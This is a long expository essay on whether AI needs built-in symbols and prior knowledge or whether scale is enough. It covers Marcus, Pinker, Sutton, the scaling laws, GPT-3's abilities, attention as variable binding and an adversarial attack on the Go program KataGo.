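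- A network that uses the same weights for every digit learns to copy 0s and 1s from the other places, and then copies the last digit correctly too. Convolution shares weights in this way, and Marcus accepts that it solves the problem for objects that move to a new place in a picture.
- A network with a single input unit for the whole number can compute y = wx + b. The examples 2 → 2 and 4 → 4 are enough to fix w = 1 and b = 0, and it then copies 15 without difficulty.
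- A language model writes a number one token after another, through the same output layer each time. It will have had to produce every digit many times in other text, so Marcus's result doesn't carry over to it directly.

The network's answer was also consistent with the training data, since "copy the number" and "round down to an even number" fit the examples equally well. People choose copying because it seems the more natural rule, so they must bring that preference to the task. Marcus and several colleagues found something similar in seven-month-old babies. After hearing two minutes of invented syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga", the babies could tell whether entirely new syllables followed the same pattern.

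The arguments for symbols and for prior knowledge overlap, because a learner that already has variables will find "copy x" simple. Nothing in the networks Marcus trained made the last digit follow the same rule as the others.

### What people bring to a new problem

Marcus's complaint about deep learning was that data are finite, so systems constantly encounter cases outside their training. He did not think the mathematics was flawed, and he wrote that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for anything else. He listed ten problems, including the need for huge datasets, poor transfer to new situations, and trouble telling causes from correlations.

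Some of his evidence was strong. A successor to DeepMind's Atari-playing network learned to play Breakout well but failed when researchers moved the paddle up or put a wall in the middle of the screen. It had not learned what a paddle or a wall was in any useful sense. In another experiment, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages that 16 models had to answer questions about, and average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

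Other parts of Marcus's argument have held up poorly. He defined a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and said that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from such a definition. He also thought that questions like whether one could make a salad out of a polyester shirt called for entirely different tools. Current language models can use the definition and answer the question. Their training data is still finite, but it includes so much text that far fewer everyday questions fall outside it.

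In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman were more specific about what was missing. They argued that young children have a basic understanding of physics and psychology. Infants expect objects to persist when out of sight and not to pass through one another, and they expect people to have goals and to pursue them sensibly. Children then learn by building causal models of how things work, not only by finding patterns. A causal model lets them answer questions about new situations, such as what would happen if a tower were twice as tall.

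Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. DeepMind's network trained on each game for about 924 hours, while the human it was compared with practiced for two, yet the network still did poorly on Frostbite. A person who knows the game can also switch goals without further practice, such as trying to get the lowest possible score or to finish just below a friend. The network would have needed retraining, because it had learned which moves bring points and had no separate model of the game.

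This is a better argument than the list of things networks got wrong in 2017, because it explains why one piece of knowledge can be used for many purposes. But it doesn't explain how a system gets its model. Lake and his colleagues took no position on whether children are born with the early knowledge or learn it quickly.

### How a hybrid system would work

Marcus proposed combining deep learning, which is good at perception, with symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction. He conceded that symbolic systems had often been brittle, but noted that most were built when far less data and computing power were available. Probabilistic programs, which Lake and his colleagues favoured and Russell also mentioned in 2020, show how such a combination could work.

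A probabilistic program for handwriting might choose at random how many strokes a character has, what shape each stroke is and where it joins the last one, and then draw the result with a slightly unsteady hand. Run forwards, it produces characters. To recognise a character, the system works backwards and asks which program probably drew it:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

The first factor on the right measures how well a program accounts for the image, and the second measures how plausible the program was before the image was considered. Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a system like this in 2015. It could draw convincing new versions of a character from an unfamiliar alphabet after seeing a single example, because it had worked out a way to draw the character and could repeat the process with small variations.

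The same formula solves Marcus's copying problem. "Return the number" and "return the number with its last binary digit set to 0" both fit the even numbers, so the first factor is the same for each and they differ only in the second, their prior probability. Suppose the system halves a program's prior probability for every extra instruction. If the second program is four instructions longer, copying is 2⁴ = 16 times as probable. The system will return 15 for 15, although it has never seen an odd number.

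The difficulty is finding the right program. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are about 10 trillion programs of ten instructions each. A neural network can learn from earlier problems which programs are worth trying first, and can also handle the raw input, for instance by picking out the strokes in a photograph. The symbolic part then runs the candidates and checks them exactly. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, divides the work in a similar way.

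Copying is the shorter program only because of the instructions somebody chose to provide, a weakness that the design's supporters don't always stress. If rounding down to an even number took one instruction and copying took five, the system would choose rounding. A researcher can easily think of suitable instructions for handwriting, but it's much harder to do so for understanding a novel, and Sutton would expect a system that learned its own instructions to work better.

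Marcus debated the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio about this in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Bengio agreed that existing networks generalised poorly to unfamiliar situations and lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. He hoped to fix both problems by extending deep learning with attention (which lets a network select the parts of its input that matter at the moment), separate modules and better ways to learn causes, rather than by attaching an old-fashioned symbolic system. Part of the disagreement was over words, since Bengio counted such additions as deep learning and Marcus thought some of them came close to what he had been asking for.

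Six months before Russell and Pinker criticised the pretraining-only claim, neither Bengio nor Marcus was defending it. They disagreed about whether designers have to supply operations over variables, which is also where Browning and LeCun locate the dispute. Attention makes even this hard to judge. Designers gave it the ability to retrieve whatever is at a given position and pass it on, which is a little like reading the value of a variable, but they did not supply any rules for using that ability.

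### Born with it or learned

People who say that AI needs prior knowledge can mean different things. Pinker emphasizes what children are born with. In the theory he and Prince sketched, a child who hears a new verb ending considers a limited, innate set of possible meanings, such as tense or number, and drops those that later sentences contradict. Marcus suggests that AI researchers look to the innate machinery of the human mind for ideas. His candidates include variables, the distinction between a kind and an individual, and the notions of space, time and objects that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has studied in infants.

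Russell cares much less about where knowledge comes from. His radio telescope example concerns knowledge that people get from books rather than knowledge they are born with.

Pretraining gives a language model a great deal of information that it can bring to a new task. Russell could accept this information as prior knowledge if the model can really reason with it. Someone who thinks the important knowledge must be present before learning starts would not be satisfied.

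Russell's requirement is very hard to deny, because a single example always fits too many hypotheses. The case for innate knowledge in machines is weaker, because it mostly rests on facts about children. A child probably needs some innate knowledge to learn to talk in a few years from the speech of a few people, but a machine that can read a large part of the internet may not need the same knowledge built in.

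### The verbs again

In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell (2018) tested a modern network on the verbs that started the argument. They used an encoder–decoder, a type of network that engineers had developed for translation. It reads a word one sound at a time and writes out another the same way, so it doesn't need Rumelhart and McClelland's triples. The network had no built-in knowledge of how English sounds work. Kirov and Cotterell used about 4,000 verbs, keeping some back for testing.

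The network formed the past tense correctly for about 99 per cent of the regular verbs it had not seen. Its few mistakes included "thun" for "thin" and "drooled" for "drawl", but nothing like "membled". It usually made new irregular verbs regular, as in "throwed", as a person would who had never heard the right form. A rule-learning program used for comparison got every regular verb right and every irregular one wrong, including those it had trained on.

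Kirov and Cotterell concluded that most of the 1988 criticisms no longer applied. This is plainly true of the criticisms about accuracy, but some others remained. The network still couldn't distinguish words that sound the same, though they thought extra labels would fix that. It also didn't go through the full sequence seen in children, who get verbs right, then wrong, then right again, although its answers for individual verbs wavered before they settled. And it could probably learn patterns that no human language has.

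Kirov and Cotterell had also compared their network with people on invented verbs such as "rife" (would the past tense be "rifed" or "rofe"?) and found that it matched people's answers slightly better than the rule-based program did. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, checked this by training the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting weights. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly. On invented ones, their correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures, which came from a single network, were near the top of the range.

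Corkery and colleagues then pooled the results of 50 networks, treating each as one participant. The older rule-based model still matched people better on six of eight measures. The networks used irregular forms too often, and preferred "chound" as the past tense of "chind" where people preferred "chind". They resembled people most closely early in training, when they still got over 90 per cent of the real irregular verbs wrong.

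This result supports rules, but not quite Pinker's version of them. In his theory, the regular rule applies to every verb equally. The model that did best has many rules of varying strength. Its designers built it to show that even regular endings sound better on some new verbs than on others, and people's answers supported that claim.

Researchers have since tested newer networks and other languages. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tests transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Spanish verbs. It uses answers from 107 native speakers, who saw two forms of an invented verb and had to supply a third. The transformers, trained only on verb forms, learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented verbs as people did.

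*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compares large language models with native speakers on the plurals of 30 invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did, probably because larger communities write more text. This shows that the models need a lot of data, but not whether they learn a rule. The researchers made each invented word by changing the first consonant of a real one, so a learner could often find the plural from a real word that rhymed with it.

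Corkery and colleagues suggest a harder test, using words that resemble no real verb. They take their example, "to out-Gorbachev", from Prasada and Pinker. English speakers add "-ed" to it without hesitation.

The retests have separated the question of whether networks can learn the past tense from the question of whether they learn it as people do, which were easy to confuse in 1988. Networks can learn it, so Pinker and Prince's examples no longer count against them as technology. The evidence so far mostly suggests that they don't learn it as people do, but this is still in doubt. The first result matters more for general intelligence, since a machine could be very capable without having a human mind.

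### What Pinker says now

Pinker has changed his mind about part of this. In *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025; recorded 12 September), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that language models could do more than he would have guessed from their design. He said his intuitions might be useless for systems with hundreds of billions of parameters and as much training as a child would get from listening for 30,000 years.

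Pinker saw two ways to interpret the models' success. Linguists and psychologists might be wrong to think that intelligence needs rules, propositions and mental models, or the models might be "doing something human-like in a very different manner than the human brain", with the help of the enormous amount that people have written. He leaned towards the second explanation, because a child can speak after two years and because the models make things up, as Marcus keeps pointing out.

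The amount of training is good evidence that models and children learn differently, but much weaker evidence about the limits of what models can do. Fabricated answers are weaker evidence even that the two learn differently, since people also misremember with confidence.

Pinker also thought that the models contain more linguistics than their designers may realise. Their many layers can capture abstract patterns, their tokens correspond roughly to meaningful parts of words, and attention connects words far apart in a sentence. He was disappointed that linguists had contributed so little directly. He wondered whether the models would need less electricity if designers built in more of what linguists know. "My hunch is yes", he said, but he added that the models were too complex for him to be sure. This is more modest than his 2020 claim. He now suggests that built-in knowledge would reduce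 the electricity needed for training, and he did not tell Cowen that the models had hit a wall.

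## The case that scale is enough

Pinker suspects that language models would work better with more linguistics built in. Richard Sutton warned against this kind of idea in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers make this mistake because they assume the computation available to them will stay constant, in which case building in their own knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so a method that is too expensive when a project starts may be affordable soon after it ends.

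### Why Sutton expects general methods to win

One of his clearest examples is speech recognition. In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the American military, sponsored a competition between speech programs. Some entrants used human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed far more computation and much less expertise. The statistical programs won, and deep learning later beat them with even less built-in knowledge and more data. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search. Programs succeeded about twenty years later than in chess, by searching on a large scale and learning to judge positions by playing against themselves.

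Sutton's essay concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. A plain language model does very little search, and it learns from human writing, not from its own experience. Anyone who cites the essay in favour of bigger language models therefore needs a further argument.

Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents. Marcus lists space and objects among the things designers might build in, so they flatly disagree on this point.

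The historical pattern is impressive, but in all four of Sutton's fields it is easy to tell whether a program has succeeded, for example by whether it wins the game or gets the words right. Success is much harder to judge in Pinker's examples, such as curing cancer. Sutton's essay also contains no numbers, so it doesn't show how much improvement to expect from a given amount of computation. Ten months later, a group mostly at OpenAI published an estimate of this for language models.

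### How loss falls with computation

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the usual loss, −ln of the probability of the correct next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 made only a slight difference. Size, data and computation mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a simple formula when the computation was well divided between a larger network and more text:

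L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Here C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. This kind of formula is called a power law, and this one held as C grew by a factor of about 100 million.

Russell said in 2020 that he just smiled at plans to scale up deep learning by another three orders of magnitude. Under this law, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 1000^−0.05, or about 0.71. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). The formula gives a loss of 1.76 for that much compute and 1.25 for a thousand times more. The typical probability of the right token would rise from e^−1.76, or 17 per cent, to e^−1.25, or 29 per cent.

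This law can't hold for ever, because the loss would approach zero, and text is not perfectly predictable. Nobody can be sure how "Her favourite colour is" will continue. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a law that has a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training on limited text.

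GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or 2.00. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a thousandfold increase in computation, split evenly, multiplies each by about 32. The loss becomes 1.69 + 0.019 + 0.095, or 1.80. The total falls by only 10 per cent, but the part above the floor of 1.69 falls by 63 per cent. People who believe in scale can reasonably prefer the second figure. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor was the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might greatly improve quality. But the floor is an estimate made by extending a curve.

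The new law also changed how developers divided computation between larger networks and more training text. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a network 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the step size in gradient descent, which usually shrinks on a set schedule during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

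To test this, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6 per cent on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023. The resulting rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Some developers now go far beyond 20, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

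### From predicting text to understanding it

None of this shows that a model can reason. The laws describe loss, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers would still need to check whether a lower loss meant better performance on tasks people care about.

The usual argument for bridging this gap is that a system can't keep getting better at predicting text unless it models what the text is about. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gave a detailed version in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in the months after GPT-3 appeared. He measures loss in bits per character. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense.

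After that, the lessons get harder and each reduces the loss by less. Suppose a model can't tell whether a sentence about a woman called Janelle needs "he" or "she". Guessing adds one bit to the loss, which is only 0.014 bits per character in a 70-character sentence. Forgetting that someone in the story died ten sentences ago adds even less. People predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen estimated that the models of the time were at least 0.4 bits worse. He argued that this gap must include everything the models fail to understand, from what happens to ice cream in a freezer to who is plotting against whom at a dinner party.

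Branwen argues that memorising would take up too much room for a model to close the gap that way. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a network could store them all. For five-digit numbers there are 8.1 billion, so with enough varied examples, the most compact way to predict the answers is to learn how to add. This partly answers Marcus's copying experiment, in which networks trained only on even numbers learned the wrong rule, because text from the internet contains plenty of odd numbers too. The reply doesn't cover cases that are unlike anything in the text.

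Branwen admitted that the argument had always felt to him like a "magic trick". It shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand a great deal, but not that training will produce a predictor close to perfect. Since each piece of reasoning reduces the loss so little, a network could keep lowering it for a very long time by learning more names and turns of phrase. A good predictor must also reproduce people's mistakes, because if most web pages contain the wrong answer to a puzzle, predicting that answer gives a lower loss than predicting the right one.

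One sceptic's essay, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, set out the enthusiasts' argument in order to reject it. The sceptic expected bigger models to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but expected "little" to come of this. The enthusiasts' argument can't show who is right, so the evidence has to come from what larger models can do.

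### What GPT-3 could do

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), came out on 28 May 2020, eighteen days before Russell and Pinker's conversation. GPT-3 kept the design of GPT-2 almost unchanged apart from its size. The team also trained seven smaller versions for comparison and tested the models by in-context learning, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt.

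Across 42 benchmarks, larger models did better and gained more from examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them specifically to learn from examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that people at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that this ability came merely from a larger model and more data.

The team invented some tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 had these scores:

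| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 26% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 9% |
| Removing random symbols from between the letters of a word | 67% |
| Solving an anagram with the first two and last two letters in place | 40% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 38% |
| Solving an anagram with only the first and last letters in place | 15% |
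| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.4% |

The reader who objected to Shah's summary of the podcast was thinking particularly of addition and anagrams, and conceded that GPT-3 did the three things on Shah's list only "at a rudimentary level".

This was a fair comment about few-shot learning. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. Two years earlier, Marcus had said that deep learning had no way to learn the invented word "schmister" from its definition. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks from its training.

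The arithmetic scores are mixed evidence on whether GPT-3 had learned to work with symbols. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit addition test problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply looking up the answers. But it didn't have a reliable rule for adding numbers of any length either. Getting each column right 93 per cent of the time would explain its score of 80 per cent on three-digit sums, but would also have given it about 69 per cent on five-digit sums, where it scored 9 per cent.

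These failures are partly due to tokenization. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) explains that software splits long numbers at unpredictable places, so the model doesn't receive neat columns of digits. It doesn't receive words letter by letter either, which makes reversing them very hard. The survey also reports that language models do better at arithmetic when the numbers are common in text, which wouldn't happen if they had learned a general rule.

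The claim about reasoning was the weakest of the three. GPT-3 still struggled with a set of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

Scrambled text soon stopped being an obstacle. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) showed that GPT-4 could handle it almost perfectly. This result fits the case for scale but is not a clean test of it, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training details.

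### Abilities that appear suddenly

The second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, and other arithmetic problems less than 10 per cent of the time. The largest model, 13 times the size, got every two-digit addition right and most three-digit ones. The loss had fallen smoothly as the models grew, with no sign that three-digit addition was about to start working. In 2022 Jason Wei and several colleagues collected many more cases like this and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that small models lack and larger ones have.

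These jumps help the case for scale because they make it risky to conclude from a model's failures that a bigger one would fail too. But they also make it harder to predict whether or when a bigger model will gain a particular ability, such as reasoning.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps result from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 per cent to 17 to 59. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to someone who saw only this score, but counting correct digits would show steady improvement.

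This explains well why some abilities seem to appear abruptly, and if anything it makes scaling more predictable. The abilities are no less real, though. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so the jump matters to anyone who needs the answer. To forecast a jump, researchers also have to know beforehand which gradual measure to watch.

Chinchilla's results suggest that a lower loss does not improve every ability. The model beat Gopher on the great majority of tests but did slightly worse on several that seem to require reasoning, including formal logic, college mathematics and mathematical induction. These tests were small parts of large benchmarks, so chance may explain some of the results.

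### The scaling hypothesis

In his essay, Branwen gave the optimistic view its best-known name, the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a design they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they only need to train bigger networks on more varied tasks and data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at all of them. Branwen compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. He contrasts it with a weaker hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, that scale matters but researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

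He supported the strong version with a calculation. The loss had roughly halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. Another thousandfold increase in computation would lower it to about 1.24, a further cut of about 30 per cent, and he asked what abilities that would bring.

The first figure appears to be in a different unit from the others. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of 10, while the formula for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms, which would make GPT-2's loss 2.3. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was then about a quarter, not a half. This helps his argument, since a smaller cut in the loss then produced all of GPT-3's new abilities. The forecast of 1.24 is more doubtful, because it comes from a formula that sets no floor on the loss. The later law of Hoffmann and colleagues has a floor of 1.69, although the two figures come from different texts and are not strictly comparable.

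Branwen's hypothesis is closer to the general-methods claim than to the pretraining-only claim. He called GPT-3 "not the whole picture, but a big part", and thought its way of learning was about as crude as possible. He imagined much larger models, trained on video and robotics as well as text, serving as the core of an agent that plans and learns from rewards. In a note from October 2025, he says this is roughly what happened. A model that reasons well only after reinforcement learning would therefore not refute his hypothesis.

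His record since then is mixed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written on GPT-3's second anniversary, he said the scaling curves had still not bent. He expected large gains from letting models write out their thoughts and from training them on their own best answers, and noted in 2025 that those gains were still coming. He wrongly predicted that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. Two of his forecasts about scale remain open. He predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by images altered to deceive them, and he now says nobody has proved this. He also predicted that models would learn continually once they trained on a live stream of data. He thinks research supports this, but developers don't yet use continual learning.

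The 2026 version of the case is broader again, because Genewein and colleagues count "effective compute", which combines cheaper hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. They estimate conservatively that it grows about tenfold a year, and if this continues, it will have grown by a factor of 1,000 by the end of the decade. That equals Russell's three orders of magnitude, but much of the growth would come from better algorithms, which researchers have to think of. So even if the forecast comes true, it won't show that making the same kind of system larger is enough. Genewein and colleagues also allow that the current approach may reach its limits by then.

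### Cost, text and extrapolation

Some critics try to prove that there is a limit to what scale can achieve. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses an argument that goes back to Georg Cantor. It lists every possible language model and every possible question, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The proof is sound, but it applies to any computer program, including one with all the symbolic parts Marcus recommends, so it gives no reason to prefer a hybrid system. It also doesn't show that the unavoidable errors concern anything important.

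A more serious objection is that each improvement takes more computation than the last. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Sutton could reply that computation keeps getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold per year over the long run. At that rate, a millionfold gain takes 34 years. Halving the loss sooner would require spending more or finding better algorithms.

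Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted a curve to results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, and found that a tenfold increase in computation soon adds less than one percentage point to the score. But his curve is an S-shape tied to two models, and it had to flatten because no score can exceed 100 per cent. The result shows that scores are nearing the test's maximum, and is very weak evidence about intelligence.

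The supply of text may limit scaling before money does. If the network and the text grow together, each thousandfold increase in computation needs about 32 times more text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model with a thousand times its computation would need about 44 trillion, and one with a million times its computation would need about 1,400 trillion. A bigger network can't make up for a shortage of text. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, even an infinitely large network trained on 10 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.78.

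Russell's complaint that the universe doesn't contain enough data was about learning behaviour from recordings of whole lives, but it partly applies here too. Developers can stretch the supply of text by using it more than once, which Hoffmann and colleagues mostly did not try, or by choosing it more carefully. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that the best balance between model size and amount of text depends on the text's quality. With better text, a model needs fewer tokens per parameter. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could also generate their own data by acting in simulations and in the real world. That might well work, but a system that learns by acting is no longer just predicting what people wrote, so its success would support Sutton and count against the claim that pretraining alone is enough.

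All of these forecasts extend curves far beyond the measurements. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, because beyond that point it predicted a lower loss than a model could reach with the amount of text they recommended. GPT-3 was already within a factor of three of that limit, so the 29 per cent figure for Russell's thousandfold increase lies mostly outside the range in which they trusted the formula.

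The newer law is uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the ideal amount of text in three ways. The estimates agree fairly well for small models, but for a network with 10 trillion parameters, one method gives 216 trillion tokens and another gives 1,425 trillion. Much of the disagreement comes from the exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant only if the exponents for size and text are almost equal, but in the fitted formula they are 0.34 and 0.28.

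Extrapolation has worked before. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had measured, and its loss was close to the predicted curve. But according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), researchers still don't know why a language model's loss follows a power law. Without that explanation, they can't work out from theory where the power law will stop holding.

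## Whether neural networks manipulate symbols

A network can lower its loss by learning general rules or by covering more special cases, and the scaling laws don't show which it has done. Russell illustrated the difference to Pinker with the game of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group is removed from the board.

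### One rule for 361 points

Russell said in the Future of Life Institute podcast that a language with the phrase "for every square" needs to state this rule only once. A plain circuit has no such phrase, so it needs a copy of the rule for each of the 361 points and has to learn each copy separately.

The simplest capture in Go is of a single stone with enemy stones on all four neighbouring points. One unit can detect this with five weights and a threshold, turning on only if the stone and all four enemy stones are present. A plain network needs 361 of these units to cover the whole board, with about 2,100 weights and thresholds in total (points at the edge have fewer neighbours).

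Each unit learns only from captures at its own point, which is a bigger problem than the count. If no training game includes a capture at a particular point, the unit there learns nothing, however many captures happen next to it. Marcus's networks failed to copy the last binary digit for much the same reason.

A convolutional network uses the same six numbers at every position on the board, so learning from a capture in one place improves the detector everywhere. Russell called this "a kind of cheating", because the designers have built "for every square" into the network. He also doubted that the brain has any way to copy weights from place to place. That is a reasonable objection to convolution as a theory of the brain, but it doesn't limit what engineers can do with convolution.

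Convolution also covers only part of the rule. Groups can be any size, so a program that checks for captures has to go from stone to stone, counting liberties, until it has visited the whole group. A programmer would write this as a loop, but a standard convolutional network has a fixed number of layers with different weights in each, so it must learn every step of the loop separately.

### Fetching a value by its role

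Transformers share weights too. They represent each token as a vector, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. If a layer learns to do something with the fifth word of a text, it doesn't need separate weights to do it with the five-hundredth.

Information moves between positions through attention. An attention head uses three sets of weights to turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The query represents what a position needs, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it will pass on. To update a position, the head does three things:

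1. It compares the position's query q with the key kⱼ of every position j it has access to. The score is q·kⱼ, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products.
2. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of position j is e^(q·kⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression for all positions. (Real transformers first divide the scores by a constant.)
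3. It multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentence "John loves Mary" shows how this can work like a variable. Suppose earlier layers have marked John with the lover's role, (1, 0), and Mary with the loved one's role, (0, 1). The head uses these roles as keys. Its values represent the people, with (1, 0) for John and (0, 1) for Mary.

A later position might use the query (0, 10) to find who is loved. The score is 10 for Mary and 0 for John, so Mary's share is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 1), which is more than 99.99 per cent. The output is almost exactly Mary's vector. Given "Mary loves John", the same weights fetch John. They would also fetch a person with the unfamiliar vector (0.6, 0.8), because the scores depend only on the role.

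The role acts as a variable and the person as its value, though training still has to produce the roles and the queries. The design avoids the 361 separate copies Russell complained about, and it goes further than convolution because the attention head can fetch information from anywhere in the text in one step.

The head still differs from a conventional program in several ways. It always mixes in a little of every other word. If a thousand other words each score 0, Mary's share falls to about 96 per cent, though training can reduce this mixing by making the scores larger. The head also depends on earlier layers to assign the roles correctly, and fetches the wrong person if they don't. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many times it can repeat a step before producing a token. To continue past that limit, it has to write out intermediate steps.

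A transformer can carry out something very close to symbol manipulation, but this doesn't show that it will learn a general rule in training rather than a simpler approximation. Go is a good test because the rule of capture is exact and programs have trained on an enormous number of games.

### A weak player that beat KataGo

Russell co-wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which reports the experiment closest to his own example. The team attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines search with a convolutional neural network, and it learned by playing against itself. Even without search, it plays about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players.

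The team trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker could predict KataGo's replies by running its network, but had no access to the weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The attacker's first method, which had little to do with capturing, was to get KataGo to pass while it was behind on points under the rules used for computer play. A game of Go ends when both players pass. This method worked 99.9 per cent of the time against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

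They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker builds a small, safe group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with a large ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could usually save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

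The attacker examined only 600 positions per move. Against KataGo without the passing rule, it had these results:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

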